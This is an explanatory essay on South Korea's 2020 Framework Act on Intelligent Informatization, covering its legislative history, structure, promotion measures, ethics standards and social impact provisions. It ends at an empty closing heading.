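# South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020)

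## What is the Act, and why did South Korea rewrite its informatization law in 2020?

The Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (지능정보화 기본법, Act No. 17344, "the 2020 Act") is a South Korean law on how the state plans for artificial intelligence, data and digital networks, promotes their use and deals with their social effects. The government promulgated it on 9 June 2020, and it took effect on 10 December 2020. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers it. The 2020 Act rewrote the 2009 Framework Act on National Informatization, which was itself a rewrite of a 1995 law. It came four and a half years before the country's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 (Asia Economy, *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*).

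"Informatization" (정보화) is the Korean policy term for spreading the production, distribution and use of information through society. It covers a ministry putting its files on computers, a village getting broadband and a pensioner learning to use a smartphone. "Intelligent informatization" extends this to AI and related technologies, which Article 2 of the Act groups as "intelligent information technology".

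A framework act (기본법, also translated "basic act") sets the aims, plans and public bodies for a policy field, so much of it is addressed to ministries and agencies. It leaves most of the detail to other laws and to decrees, including an enforcement decree (시행령), which the president issues. The 2020 Act's enforcement decree is Decree No. 31220, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2020) dates to 8 December 2020, two days before the Act took effect.

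In South Korea, a partial amendment to a statute changes individual articles without renumbering the rest, so a law amended many times accumulates gaps and inserted articles. The old informatization law had reached that state by October 2018. In the version listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2018), Articles 9 and 10 are empty, Articles 23-2 and 23-3 follow Article 23, and the provisions on internet addiction run from Article 30 to Article 30-8 with three gaps. In 2020 the National Assembly used a full revision (전부개정), which replaces the entire text at once, renumbers it and can give the law a new name.

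### The earlier laws

*A Study on Legislative Implication and Legislation Principles* (2010) divides the legal history of Korean informatization into three periods, each based on one statute: a 1986 computer network law, the 1995 promotion law and the 2009 national informatization law.

The 1986 law dealt with computer equipment and networks. In 1983 the government had announced a plan for five national computer networks, serving administration, finance, education and research, defence, and public security. Before the law, the project ran on presidential instructions, according to the policy history *National Informatization Policy in Korea*. The National Computerization Agency began technical work for the networks in January 1987. After several name changes, it became the National Information Society Agency (NIA), which Article 12 of the 2020 Act provides for.

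The 2020 Act descends directly from the Framework Act on Informatization Promotion, Act No. 4969 of 4 August 1995. (*National Informatization Policy in Korea* dates the law to 1996, when its coordinating committee and first national plan appeared, but the Korea Legislation Research Institute lists the statute under the 1995 date.) According to *The Trends and Reality of Korean National Information Policy* (1998), the law aimed to raise the quality of life and develop the economy by promoting informatization, laying the foundation for a telecommunications industry and improving the infrastructure. It provided for a committee under the prime minister to coordinate the ministries, and an Informatization Promotion Fund to pay for the work.

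The 1986 computer network law stayed in force alongside the 1995 statute, and the two overlapped. In 1998 the Ministry of Information and Communication, then the responsible ministry, proposed to remove duplicate provisions from the older law and move the legal basis of the National Computerization Agency into the newer one. *전산망보급 확장과 이용촉진에 관한 법률 개정 추진*, its notice of the planned amendments, called the 1995 statute the basic law for the informatization of state and society. The practice of treating one framework act as the central law, with narrower laws around it, was therefore already in place in the 1990s.

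President Lee Myung-bak's administration abolished the ministry in February 2008 and split its functions among four agencies. The administration believed that the IT industry had reached its limit as a source of growth and that the gains would now come from using IT in other sectors. The Assembly then fully revised the 1995 law into the Framework Act on National Informatization, Act No. 9705 of 22 May 2009. *National Informatization Policy in Korea* describes the change as a shift from promoting informatization to using knowledge and information.

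The goal of the 2009 law was a "knowledge-information society". *The Paradigm Shift of Intelligence Information Society* (Kim, 2016) paraphrases the legal definition as a society in which knowledge and information, through informatization, create value and drive development in every field, including administration, the economy, culture and industry. The law's article titles, listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2010), include a section on managing "knowledge information resources", with rules on standardizing them and designating the important ones, and a chapter on preventing the "adverse effects" of informatization, such as the digital divide and internet addiction.

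Thirteen further acts amended this law between February 2010 and October 2018. In March 2013, the presidential council that had coordinated policy was removed, along with the two articles on it. The amendments also added provisions on data centers and "leading projects", and expanded the single article on internet addiction into a group covering plans, response centers, specialist staff and education. No article title in the 2018 version mentions artificial intelligence, algorithms or data as such.

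### AlphaGo and the "intelligent information society"

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in a match in Seoul. The match revived discussion of AI policy in Korea, which had been dormant for some years. *지능정보사회 대응을 위한 법제도 조사연구* (2017), a study of law for the intelligent information society by the state-funded Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), describes the earlier efforts as a failure. From 2007 the government tried to write a charter of robot ethics, hoping to present it at an international engineering conference, and passed a law to promote intelligent robots. The charter effort missed its goal, in SPRi's judgment because the executive ran it, slighted the experts and failed to bring engineers, social scientists and policymakers together.

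The government responded in December 2016 with a Mid- to Long-Term Comprehensive Plan for the Intelligent Information Society, which, as Lee (2017) notes, combined technology, industrial and social policy. An accompanying act was soon under discussion. Despite the enthusiasm, Seong and Hwang (2017), in *지능정보시대의 전망과 정책대응 방향 모색*, found too few empirical studies for a broad review of the literature on the coming "intelligent information age".

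The contents of such a law were still undecided. Kim, a researcher at SPRi writing in the months after the match, wanted the legal debate to start early because he thought it would be too late to respond once machines had overtaken people. He asked whether robots could hold rights or have legal personality, who should own what an AI creates, how the authorities might "detain" a robot that broke the law, and whether a robot tax should pay for a basic income. He also argued that no single ministry could handle all these issues. Few of the more speculative ones appear in the article titles of the 2020 Act. Article 55 covers changes in employment and work environments, which relates to his worry about jobs, but its title includes nothing as specific as a robot tax.

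SPRi's own study was less enthusiastic about legislation. It argued that the executive already had the legal basis it needed to promote the industry, and that regulation by statute was premature at the current level of the technology. It called instead for concrete rules of conduct to be set soon for researchers, designers, manufacturers, managers and users, through a non-binding guideline of about twenty articles supported by a national AI ethics committee. This is a serious objection to having a new framework act, because if the promotion powers already exist and the restrictions should wait, a new statute can do little except reorganize existing law.

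Officials and law professors discussed the options in public. The National Information Society Agency's newsletter *디지털 통(通)* (2017) reports a debate in Seoul on 17 April 2017 about law for the "fourth industrial revolution", then a popular term for an economy built on AI and connected machines. Kim Min-ho of Sungkyunkwan University moderated, and the panel included Kim Hyun-kyung of Seoul National University of Science and Technology and Kwon Yong-hyun, an official from the science ministry's intelligent information task force. Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance suggested that if changing the whole legal system was unrealistic, the government should consider regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new services under temporary exemptions.

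### Why a revision and not a new law

The same year, Kim Hyun-kyung and Kim Min-ho proposed overhauling the national informatization law to create an Intelligent Information Society Act. They reasoned that data and algorithms, the core of intelligent information technology, both ultimately rest on information technology, which was the old law's subject. That law also reflected the history of Korean informatization policy. Their version would have added regulation able to adapt to new technologies and services, an infrastructure of intelligent networks and national data, and systems designed for trust.

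The Assembly took this route in 2020, though under a different title. Continuity is probably the best explanation. A separate act would have left two framework acts with overlapping plans and programs, which was the problem the ministry was trying to fix in 1998. South Korea also already had national plans, an informatization officer in each public body, a council of those officers, and the NIA. The Assembly had a precedent too, having turned the 1995 law into the 2009 law by the same method.

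By then, policy had moved beyond the 2009 law's vocabulary. In December 2018, the government adopted the Sixth Basic Plan for National Informatization, covering 2018 to 2022. Its title identified it as a plan under the 2009 law, but according to *National Informatization Policy in Korea*, it emphasized preparing for a "hyper-connected intelligent society", a term that appeared in none of the law's article titles.

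The National AI Strategy, which all the ministries announced jointly on 17 December 2019, added pressure from the top. The law firm Shin & Kim (2019), in *Korean Government Announces National AI Strategy to Bolster the Economy*, counted 100 action plans under nine strategies and reported that the government hoped for an economic effect of 455 trillion won (about $389 billion) or more by 2030. The strategy's motto on regulation was "allow first and regulate later". The government also undertook to build a basic legal framework for the AI era, with basic concepts, principles and policies against adverse effects. It left open whether to write new laws or amend existing ones, and planned a task force to work out which were needed. The 2020 Act was promulgated less than six months after the strategy was announced. That is a short time for a law of seventy articles, so the strategy more likely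 helped along a revision already in preparation than started one.

The 20th National Assembly very probably passed the informatization bill on 20 May 2020, when it passed 133 bills at its last plenary session. Lim's *The 20th National Assembly Passes 133 Bills in Final Plenary Session* does not mention the bill. It concentrates on bills of wider public interest, such as the one that ended the state-backed certificates Koreans had needed for online transactions since 1999. But the informatization law was promulgated on 9 June, and the roughly 15,000 bills still pending were due to lapse on 29 May. If the old Assembly had not passed the bill, the new one would have had to do so in its first days.

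In a note on a digital inclusion bill (*디지털포용법안 발의*), the law firm Shin & Kim (2021) called the 2020 Act a law prepared for the era of the fourth industrial revolution.

### The seven chapters

The Act has seven chapters and seventy articles. The table compares its article titles, in English translation (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2020), with those of the October 2018 version of the old law. "New" means that no article in the older version has a matching title. The old law may still have covered some of the same substance under other titles, and articles with matching titles may have new wording.

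| Chapter | Articles | Carried over | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, principles, relation to other statutes | Responsibilities of the state and local governments (4) |
| II. Policies and promotion system | 6–12 | National plans, action plans, informatization officers and their council, NIA | None |
| III. Promotion in each sector | 13–19 | Public, regional and private informatization, cooperation with private bodies, intellectual property | Sectoral plans (13), expansion to the private sector (18) |
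| IV. Technology and services | 20–33 | Standardization, use of services, leading projects | Technology development (20), technical standards (21), training and academic staff (23–25), commercialization and patents (26–27), small firms (28), distribution (29), regulatory reform (31), hub districts (33) |
| V. Foundation for intelligent informatization | 34–43 | National and research networks, interconnection, data centers, internet addresses | Overall infrastructure policy (34), data policy (42), distribution and use of data (43) |
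| VI. Foundation for intelligent information society | 44–63 | Information culture, digital divide, accessibility, overdependence, information security, ethics, users' rights | Employment (55), social impact assessments (56), infrastructure safety and protective measures (59–60), privacy by design (61) |
| VII. Supplementary provisions | 64–70 | Funding, international cooperation, surveys, annual reports, fines | None |

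Most of the new material is in Chapter IV, where eleven of the fourteen articles have no counterpart by title in the old law. Most of these eleven support developers and firms through training, commercialization, help for small companies, and special leave for university staff. Chapter II, which covers who plans and who coordinates, is almost the same as the old system, with new names, and does not restore the presidential council of 2009.

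In other parts of the Act, the drafters kept old subjects but changed the terms. Articles on data replaced those on "knowledge information resources", and the old law's broadband networks became "hyper-connected" intelligent ones. "Internet addiction" became "overdependence on intelligent information services", and Articles 51 to 54 still provide for plans, response centers, trained experts and education. The drafters removed the old heading about preventing the adverse effects of informatization and moved most of the provisions under it to Chapter VI, the longest in the Act at twenty articles. That chapter also contains new provisions on employment and social impact, alongside the earlier ones on the digital divide and ethics.

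## What does the Act count as intelligent information technology, and what must the state do to promote it?

Article 2 sets the scope of the 2020 Act with four terms: intelligent information technology, intelligent informatization, intelligent information society and intelligent information service. Most of them depend on the first, because the Act defines intelligent informatization largely by the technology that people apply, and intelligent information society by the informatization that takes place in it.

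### The definitions

Asia Economy's *Will the Intelligent Information Society Remain Just a Slogan?*, a 2021 column by Shin Minsu, a business professor at Hanyang University, paraphrases two of the definitions. Intelligent informatization (item 5) means applying or combining intelligent information technology "or other technologies" to make activities in society possible or to improve them. It builds on the production, distribution or use of information. An intelligent information society (item 6, which the column misprints as part of Article 12) uses intelligent informatization to create value and drive development in industry, the economy, society, culture and administration. This is very close to the old law's definition of a "knowledge-information society", with the new term replacing the old one.

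In a March 2017 article, SPRi explained "intelligent information technology" as "AI, ICBM". ICBM is Korean industry shorthand for four other technologies: the internet of things, cloud computing, big data and mobile networks. SPRi described a chain from connected devices, which sense and exchange information without human help, through big data to AI.

That article predates the Act by three years, but the government still counted in much the same way after the Act took effect. *Next Year's National Informatization Budget 11.5 Trillion Won* (Koo, 2021) reports a draft budget of about $10 billion for 2022. The Ministry of Science and ICT classed 47.5% of it as spending on intelligent information technology.

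| Category | Draft 2022 budget (trillion won) | Change from 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 1.11 | +25.8% |
| Data | 2.0 | +17.8% |
| Cloud computing | 1.45 | +34.3% |
| Connected devices | 1.08 | +4.9% |
| All intelligent information technology | 5.48 | not given |
| All national informatization | 11.54 | +15.1% |

AI made up about a fifth of the spending on intelligent information technology, and cloud computing grew faster. The four categories add up to about 5.64 trillion won, more than the total for the whole group, so the ministry must have counted some projects twice. The most likely overlap is the 699 billion won for "AI data", which Koo lists under data. The budget headings show what officials took the term to cover, although they are not a legal definition.

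Two products show how broad the definitions are. Hospital software that has learned from thousands of scans to spot tumors uses machine learning, so it counts as AI on any reading. A network of water meters might send hourly readings to a city office, where a program raises an alarm if the flow passes a fixed limit. This system doesn't learn, but it still belongs under connected devices and data in the government's budget. Even if such simple meters were not intelligent information technology, installing them could still be intelligent informatization, because item 5 also covers "other technologies". It is hard to think of a public computer project that would fall outside the definitions.

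"Intelligent information service" is probably just as broad, because the Act uses the term in the articles that replaced the old provisions on internet addiction. Unless the drafters meant to stop covering most internet addiction, the term must include ordinary games, video sites and social media, whether or not AI runs them.

The breadth of this definition does little harm in promotion, because a ministry can put a water-meter project and a cancer-detection project in the same plan without deciding which one counts as AI. It would cause far more trouble in a law that placed duties on the makers of AI systems, because firms would need to know whether their products were covered. The AI Basic Act has its own definition of AI.

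### Who plans, and who approves the plans

Article 6 provides for a comprehensive plan for the intelligent information society, and Article 7 for action plans to carry it out. The two comprehensive plans since 2020 each cover three years, the Seventh from 2023 to 2025 and the Eighth from 2026 to 2028. Their numbering continues from the plans under the old law, the last of which was a five-year plan that ran until 2022. For the Act's first two years, the government therefore followed a plan it had adopted before the Act existed. This mattered less because the plan's stated purpose was already to bring about "intelligent informatization", as shown by the title of the OECD's database entry on it, *지능정보화 구현을 위한 제6차 국가정보화 기본계획*.

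The science ministry draws up the comprehensive plan with the other ministries, and the interministerial ICT Strategy Committee approves it. The committee approved the eighth plan on 27 March 2026, nearly three months into the period it covers, according to *6G상용화·디지털격차 해소, AI 3대 강국 도약 기본계획 확정* (정, 2026).

The government does not seem to have made AI policy mainly through either plan. Shortly before the ministry started on the Seventh, Park Yoon-gyu, head of its ICT policy office, promised to spread digital innovation across all sectors of the economy and society, but that promise included no specific commitment on AI. The Eighth shares a single document with a basic plan for promoting the ICT industry. 정 lists its main aims as bringing 6G mobile networks to market, closing the digital divide and making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

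A separate and more detailed government plan for AI, the Korea AI Action Plan, covers the same three years. The National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry issued it in February 2026, a month before the Eighth comprehensive plan. It covers twelve areas, including computing infrastructure, home-grown AI models, training, regulation, defense, and the use of AI in industry and government. To prepare the draft, the committee and its working groups held about a hundred meetings in three months and consulted a council of chief AI officers, who hold vice-ministerial rank and meet under a senior presidential secretary. South Korea now has two sets of plans and two councils of officers, and the newer plan and council have more political weight on AI.

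The yearly action plans are closer to the daily work of government. Each ministry, agency and local government writes its own. For 2022, Koo counted plans from 57 central agencies and 245 local governments. The enforcement decree from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) sets out the steps in Articles 3 to 5: drawing up the plans, commenting on the review of reports about earlier performance, and confirming the plans. (The decree has changed since then. Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation* records a version in force from 27 March 2025.)

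Article 8 provides for an intelligent informatization officer in each public body, and Article 9 for a council of these officers. In December 2021 the council discussed the draft plans for 2022. Article 10 provides for the "adjustment" of conflicting policies between bodies, and Article 8 of the decree sets out the procedure.

The same arrangements extend to local government, though slowly. In November 2023, almost three years after the Act took effect, a councillor in Geumcheon, a district of Seoul, introduced a bill to rewrite the district's informatization ordinance, citing the change in national law. The bill provided for a local action plan, an informatization officer, consultation before the district starts a project, and training for officials and residents.

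The NIA, the agency in Article 12, does much of the practical work. Since 2019 it has run trials that use intelligent information technology to help people with disabilities, older people and others who have difficulty in daily life. *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces 2021 New Intelligent Informatization Projects* (Cha, 2021) reports a call for four new trials to run alongside the two best from the year before. The program is older than the Act, which gave it a new legal setting.

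Shin Minsu's column urged South Korea to leave behind the top-down model of industrialization that had worked since the 1960s and rely more on companies, civic groups and individuals connected through networks. His criticism of that model applies to this whole system, because the planning chapter starts with a central plan and has some three hundred public bodies write plans to match. In the system's defense, these plans are for the public bodies' own projects, and someone has to stop two agencies from building the same database.

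### Research, people and regulation

The promotion measures begin in Chapter IV. A Korean statute can require the government to act ("shall") or only permit it to ("may"), and a title such as "Support for Small and Medium Enterprises" (Article 28) does not show which applies. The difference matters less here than in a law on welfare benefits, because even if the state must support small firms, the amount depends on the yearly budget. The duty to plan seems firmer in practice, since about three hundred bodies filed plans for 2022.

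Article 20 covers the development of the technology. Under the decree, the government can designate specialist research institutes for this purpose and revoke their designation. Articles 21 and 22 cover technical standards and standardization, which help products from different makers work together. The decree also has an article on standardization projects.

Articles 24 and 25 deal with leave of absence for university staff and researchers, and with "special cases" that let them hold a second post. In Korean statutes, a special case is an exception to a rule in another law, so these articles appear to change what particular people may do, whereas most of the chapter offers help. AI specialists were scarce, and a university that could not lend a professor to a startup might lose the professor. The decree has no matching article, so any details must come from the Act itself or from the institutions'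 own rules.

Article 31 is about regulatory reform. On 24 December 2020, two weeks after the Act took effect, the government issued a roadmap for AI laws and regulation with thirty tasks. In it, the government described AI as creating value in combination with data, cloud computing and 5G networks. The budget has a similar list, but with connected devices instead of 5G. The government also warned of unfair treatment by algorithms, wider social gaps and sudden changes in employment. The tasks came out of a year of discussion, so officials had begun the work well before Article 31 took effect and would probably have finished it without the article.

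Articles 32 and 33 provide for "leading projects", meant to show others what the technology can do, and for hub districts where these projects can be concentrated. Article 20 of the decree sets out how the government designates the districts.

### Networks, data centers and data

Chapter V covers infrastructure, with Articles 34 to 39 dealing with overall policy, a national network for public bodies, a research network, the expansion and interconnection of networks, and the institutions responsible for them. Articles 23 and 24 of the decree cover requests to build or lease conduits (the pipes that carry cables) and mediation when the parties disagree. These may be the most practical provisions in the Act for a company that owns conduits or runs a network.

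The state still plays a large role in networks. Digital Today's *NIA holds briefing on AI network project* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the ministry and the NIA presented six AI network projects and their application schedule to industry. They held the briefing with the AI Network Alliance, a domestic consultative body. Firms can choose whether to apply for such projects, through which the government offers money and access.

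Article 40 promotes the building and operation of data centers. The decree adds support for private centers and for keeping public bodies' online services stable. Even so, according to Shin & Kim, electricity shortages and complicated permits continued to hold back investment in AI data centers, and on 7 May 2026 the National Assembly passed a special act to speed up construction. The special act merged six bills, four from the ruling party and two from the opposition, and is due to take effect in February 2027. It is the most important new law on data centers, and it defines the facilities it covers by reference to Article 25 of the AI Basic Act rather than Article 40.

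Much the same happened with data, and sooner. Article 42 provides for data policy and Article 43 for the distribution and use of data. The decree adds a consultative body of public and private members and an Integrated Data Support Center. But on 8 December 2020, two days before the Act took effect, the lawmaker Jo Seung-rae introduced a bill for a separate data framework act. The Assembly passed it on 28 September 2021, and it was due to take effect in April 2022. The science ministry said in a press release that the industry had long been asking for such a law. The data act set up a national data policy committee and provided for the valuation of data, the training of data brokers, and a system for firms that trade or analyze data to report their business to the government.

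None of these subjects appears in the titles of Articles 42 and 43 or of the decree's articles on data. The two articles were evidently too general for an industry that wanted rules on buying and selling. Parts of a framework act are often this general, because the act can cover a policy field before the legislature is ready to deal with it in detail. In this case, the detailed bill was introduced before the two articles took effect.

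### What binds private firms

The promotion chapters mostly offer help to firms, and firms that don't want it can largely ignore them. But a network operator may have to deal with the rules on interconnection and conduits, and a research institute can lose its designation. The safety and privacy provisions in Chapter VI raise separate questions about duties.

Sung-su Shin (2025), in *A Study on the Necessity of Revising the Framework Act*, argues that the Act covers only the early stages of policy planning and implementation, although AI now influences important decisions in many fields. He finds that the Act does not make clear who is responsible for a decision made by AI, and he calls for stronger safeguards in the Act itself. His description of the planning and promotion chapters seems right, but his case for revising this particular law is weaker. The Assembly had already passed the AI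 Basic Act when he wrote, and a second set of duties for the same developers could bring back the overlap that the full revision of 2020 avoided.

The Act's penalty clause, Article 70, provides for administrative fines (과태료), which a public authority imposes without a criminal conviction. Article 56 of the decree sets the standards for imposing them. Their most likely target is misuse of the accessibility certificate, a mark for websites and other services that people with disabilities can use. Nine of the decree's 56 articles deal with this certificate, including one on how holders may display and advertise it, and the decree covers no other scheme in as much detail. A fine for a false accessibility mark would protect people who rely on the mark, but it would not penalize a company whose AI system had made a harmful decision.

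## What does the Act say about ethics, safety and social effects, and what came of it?

The 2020 Act covers ethics, safety and social effects in Chapter VI, mostly in a separate section on the safety and reliability of intelligent information technology (Articles 57 to 63). The article titles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute don't show how strict the duties are, but the government's later statements and actions give some idea of how much these articles mattered.

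These concerns were familiar before the Act. Yang (2018), in *Safety Issues of Artificial Intelligence and Policy Responses*, sorted the dangers of AI into four groups: lack of transparency and neglect of ethics in development, malfunctions for which nobody is clearly responsible, and invasions of privacy. Yang wanted better law on privacy and responsibility. The Act has an article on privacy, but it left the gap on responsibility that Sung-su Shin criticized.

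### The four principles of 2018

In April 2018 the government published ethics guidelines for the intelligent information society, drawn up with the private sector. Their four principles are publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. The initials of the same four form the "PACT" in Seoul PACT, a set of AI ethics principles. The paper *Seoul PACT* (Kim Myuhng-joo, 2019) applies that set to government services that use AI.

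If a city uses a program to choose which elderly residents a social worker should visit, publicness means the program should serve all residents, including those with few digital records. Accountability means a specific person or office, known to everyone in advance, is responsible for a missed visit. Controllability means the staff can overrule the program or switch it off. Transparency means residents can find out that a program made the choice, and roughly why.

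Kim Myuhng-joo objected that most proposals on AI ethics focused on developers. A city, for example, could misuse an AI program even if the developers had followed a perfect code of conduct, so the officials who run it need rules too.

Article 62 is titled "Ethics for Intelligent Information Society", which is almost exactly the subject of the 2018 guidelines. They were probably its model.

The Korea Communications Commission, then the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research institute, issued their own principles on 11 November 2019. AI, big data and connected devices were entering the services the commission regulated, and it wanted providers and users to rethink their roles. According to Shin & Kim, the commission intended the principles for government, companies and users, and planned to keep revising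 them as the technology spread. The 2018 guidelines and the 2019 principles both predate the 2020 Act, so neither is based on it.

### The 2020 AI Ethics Standards

The government announced the national AI Ethics Standards on 23 December 2020, thirteen days after the Act took effect. In its press release, the science ministry (과기정통부, 2020) traced them to the National AI Strategy of December 2019 and to a worldwide trend that included the OECD's recommendation on AI. Neither the release nor the standards cite Article 62 or any other part of the Act. The Act's vocabulary appears only once in the standards, in a line about people who are easily left out of the "intelligent information society".

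The timetable also suggests that the ethics work was separate from the Act. A group of ethics experts began work in April 2020, two months before the Act was promulgated. They compared Korean and foreign principles, wrote a draft and spent three months consulting academics, companies and civic groups. The ministry published the draft on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December. The public had less than four weeks to respond to the draft before the final version.

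The standards name "humanity" as their highest value and derive three principles from it. Under the principle of human dignity, people have a worth that no machine can replace, and AI must not harm their lives or their mental or physical health. The principle of the common good calls for AI that improves general welfare and remains accessible to vulnerable groups. The third principle is that AI is a tool for human life and should be developed and used ethically and in line with that purpose. Ten requirements state these principles in more practical terms.

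| Requirement | Main content |
| --- | --- |
| Human rights | Respect the rights and freedoms that all people hold equally |
| Privacy | Protect privacy throughout development and use; try to minimize misuse of personal data |
| Diversity | Minimize bias by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion and nationality; try to spread the benefits |
| No harm | Do not use AI to hurt people; try to prepare for risks |
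| Publicness | Use AI for the common interest; educate people so as to limit its bad effects |
| Solidarity | Consider future generations; give different groups a fair chance to take part |
| Data management | Use data only for its intended purpose; manage its quality to reduce bias |
| Accountability | Make clear how responsibility is divided among developers, providers and users |
| Safety | Try to prevent risks; try to let users control a system that makes obvious errors |
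| Transparency | Try to make AI as explainable as its use requires; tell people in advance that a product uses AI and what its risks are |

Publicness, accountability and transparency remain separate requirements, as they were in 2018. Controllability is now part of safety and is weaker, since developers need only try to give users a way to control a faulty system. The duty to tell people that a product uses AI is unqualified. This difference in wording matters less than it would in a statute, because the ministry described the whole document as a moral and self-regulatory norm.

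The requirements can conflict. For example, explaining why a hospital's program flagged one patient might reveal information about other patients in its data. The standards don't rank the requirements and leave such cases to discussion among the people affected. This is sensible for a general document, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to choose between requirements.

According to an appendix, the standards do not cover AI that is conscious or has its own personality. They therefore leave out the questions about robots' rights that had seemed urgent after AlphaGo. The appendix also rejects "human species-centrism", although the standards describe AI as a means for people.

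Compliance is voluntary, but Shin & Kim advised companies to take note of the standards because they set a direction for AI development across the country. The ministry promised checklists for developers, providers and users, along with ethics education. Some of this followed. Lee Sang-wook (2024), in *UNESCO Issue Brief*, mentions self-assessment checklists and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI. Lee, a philosopher at Hanyang University, considers South Korea fairly exemplary in carrying out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

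### The 2026 AI Ethics Principles

On 21 August 2026 the ministries jointly issued new national AI Ethics Principles. The 2020 standards had opened with worries about the misuse of technology and biased data, and the 2026 principles open with a longer list of issues. For individuals, the ministries name overdependence on AI and a loss of autonomy. For society, they name changes in employment, disinformation that threatens democratic decisions, and fair payment for the data and creative works used to train AI. They also include the burden on resources and the environment, and the effects on future generations.

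The 2020 Act already covered overdependence, but the passage on the new principles' status refers to the AI Basic Act. The principles are for everyone involved in developing or using AI, so users share the responsibility, as they did under the 2019 and 2020 documents.

### Safety, privacy and users' rights

In its December 2020 roadmap, the government described the Act as basic legislation for developing intelligent information technology and promoting the industry. It listed AI ethics, algorithmic transparency and responsibility for AI among the areas where planning and action had fallen short. Officials evidently did not think Articles 60 to 63 had settled these matters.

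The Act addressed safety in Article 60 and left room for safety rules, but the government still had most of the technical work to do. According to the roadmap, no system existed for evaluating or verifying bias and errors in algorithms, and technical standards for AI in high-risk fields were still to be written, with a target of late 2022.

In *AI 안전을 위한 규제와 거버넌스* (2024), a paper on regulating AI safety, Kim Yun-myung, a legal scholar at Chonnam National University, shows what such rules might contain. Kim wants developers to keep clear records, because even they often cannot explain a system's decision and investigators will need the records after an accident. Kim also argues that services that fail set conditions should not reach consumers, and that systems should have a forced shutdown or other emergency measures built in for cases where the system itself is the problem. Almost four years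 after Article 60 took effect, Kim still described South Korea as having no law that governed AI.

In 2026 the ministry drafted a detailed notice on AI safety under a different law, the AI Basic Act. The notice sets out how companies are to meet their safety duties under Article 32 of that law. On 24 August the BSA (2026), an association of software companies, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until work on revising the AI Basic Act was finished.

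Article 61 is about privacy by design, the practice of building the protection of personal data into a product from the start. For example, a hospital's software might remove patients' names before analysis so that a later leak does less damage. The privacy requirement in the 2020 standards follows the same idea by covering every stage from development to use.

Article 63 deals with users' rights. In late December 2020, when it was already in force, the government found that people had no general legal basis for demanding an explanation of an automated decision based on their personal data, or for objecting to one. Only people with automated credit scores could do so, under a credit information law amended that year. The government planned to fill the gap by changing the Personal Information Protection Act, and by 2024 Kim Yun-myung could cite that act for a right to an explanation and a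 right to refuse automated processing. The best protection for a job applicant rejected by a program therefore came from data protection law rather than Article 63.

Article 55, on employment, probably works in a similar way. The government's concrete plans for people who find work through online platforms were to extend employment insurance to them and revise workplace safety rules. Both belong to labor law, under a different ministry. A general article on changes in work can support such measures politically, but it doesn't provide the insurance that a delivery rider needs after losing work.

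### The social impact assessments

According to Lee Sang-wook, Article 56 recommends a social impact assessment for AI and other intelligent information services. This led to a trial by the NIA in 2023, more than two years after the Act took effect. The trial looked at AI services in health care and finance, using a survey and in-depth interviews with service providers and experts.

A weakness of this method is that neither providers, who know how their systems work, nor experts, who can point out risks, can speak for patients who were misdiagnosed or borrowers who were refused a loan. For 2024 the NIA planned to assess education and transport services and to include members of the public, which would fill part of this gap. But surveys and interviews mainly collect opinions and experiences. To find out how often a lending program wrongly refuses people, an assessor would need records of its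 decisions and of what happened to the borrowers afterwards.

KISDI, one of two other state bodies assessing AI at about the same time, developed an ethical impact assessment for the science ministry. It published a draft in November 2023 and a final version in 2024. Assessors choose a type of AI product or service, do background research, assess the ethical effects, and write a report with policy proposals. They examine how the service affects each of the ten requirements in the voluntary 2020 standards, then look for ways to increase the benefits and reduce the harm. The assessment puts those standards to practical use without relying on Article 62. KISDI planned to try it on an actual service in 2024.

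The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) runs a broader technology assessment every year under the Framework Act on Science and Technology, covering economic, legal, environmental and gender effects as well as social ones. The 2024 subject was trustworthy and safe AI, including medical AI and humanoid robots. There is a case for both a broad study of a technology and a closer look at particular services, but it is harder to see why the NIA and KISDI each needed a way of assessing AI services, especially as the AI Basic Act now has its own impact assessment.

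Lee Sang-wook treats all three as South Korea's version of the ethical impact assessment that UNESCO recommends. He wants the government to use assessments of AI services to show companies what is missing and how to fix it, which he thinks matters more than scoring them. Companies might well be more open with an assessor who is there to help. But they could also ignore the advice, and a recommendation under Article 56 would do little to stop them.

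### Voluntary compliance and its critics

The government deliberately made its 2020 ethics standards voluntary. The Ministry of Science and ICT argued that self-regulation would respect companies' autonomy, encourage the technology and adapt to technical and social change. It also said that general principles would leave room for more detailed rules in particular fields. In the roadmap, the government argued that regulating algorithms directly would discourage their development and reduce the benefits of AI. It preferred companies to evaluate and supervise their own algorithms first, supported by official guidelines and recommended internal audits. If that proved insufficient, it would consider amending the 2020 Act from 2023 onwards.

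This was a reasonable position in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, because detailed rules written for the systems of the time might have become outdated. The plan also treated the Act as a law to which binding rules could be added later, which helps explain why its original provisions were mild.

Lee Sang-wook writes that by 2024 the leading AI countries had come to see grave risks in letting companies regulate their own very large generative models, although most Korean companies still argued that government intervention would hold back innovation. He supported bringing Korean law into line with international practice, but warned against adding requirements unique to South Korea that would raise costs for its companies.

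Kim Yun-myung goes further and challenges the idea that light regulation is always good for business. He was writing about voluntary AI ethics in general, but his argument also applies to these provisions. He argues that companies can adapt to a strict rule if it is clear, but can do little about an uncertain one. Under "allow first and regulate later", the motto of the 2019 strategy, a company may invest heavily in a product that a later rule makes worthless. He wants clear standards set in advance for particular services and business models, not for the underlying technology. He also proposes no-fault liability, so that injured people would not have to prove a developer's negligence.

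Kim acknowledges that a company meeting clear standards may be able to escape liability even if its product hurts someone. He also thinks ethics will still matter, because no law can cover every choice developers make and consumers may abandon a product they don't trust. Consumer pressure works better on a chatbot, which people can stop using, than on a hiring program, which applicants don't choose and may not know about.

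## How did the Act lead to the AI Basic Act, and what is left of it?

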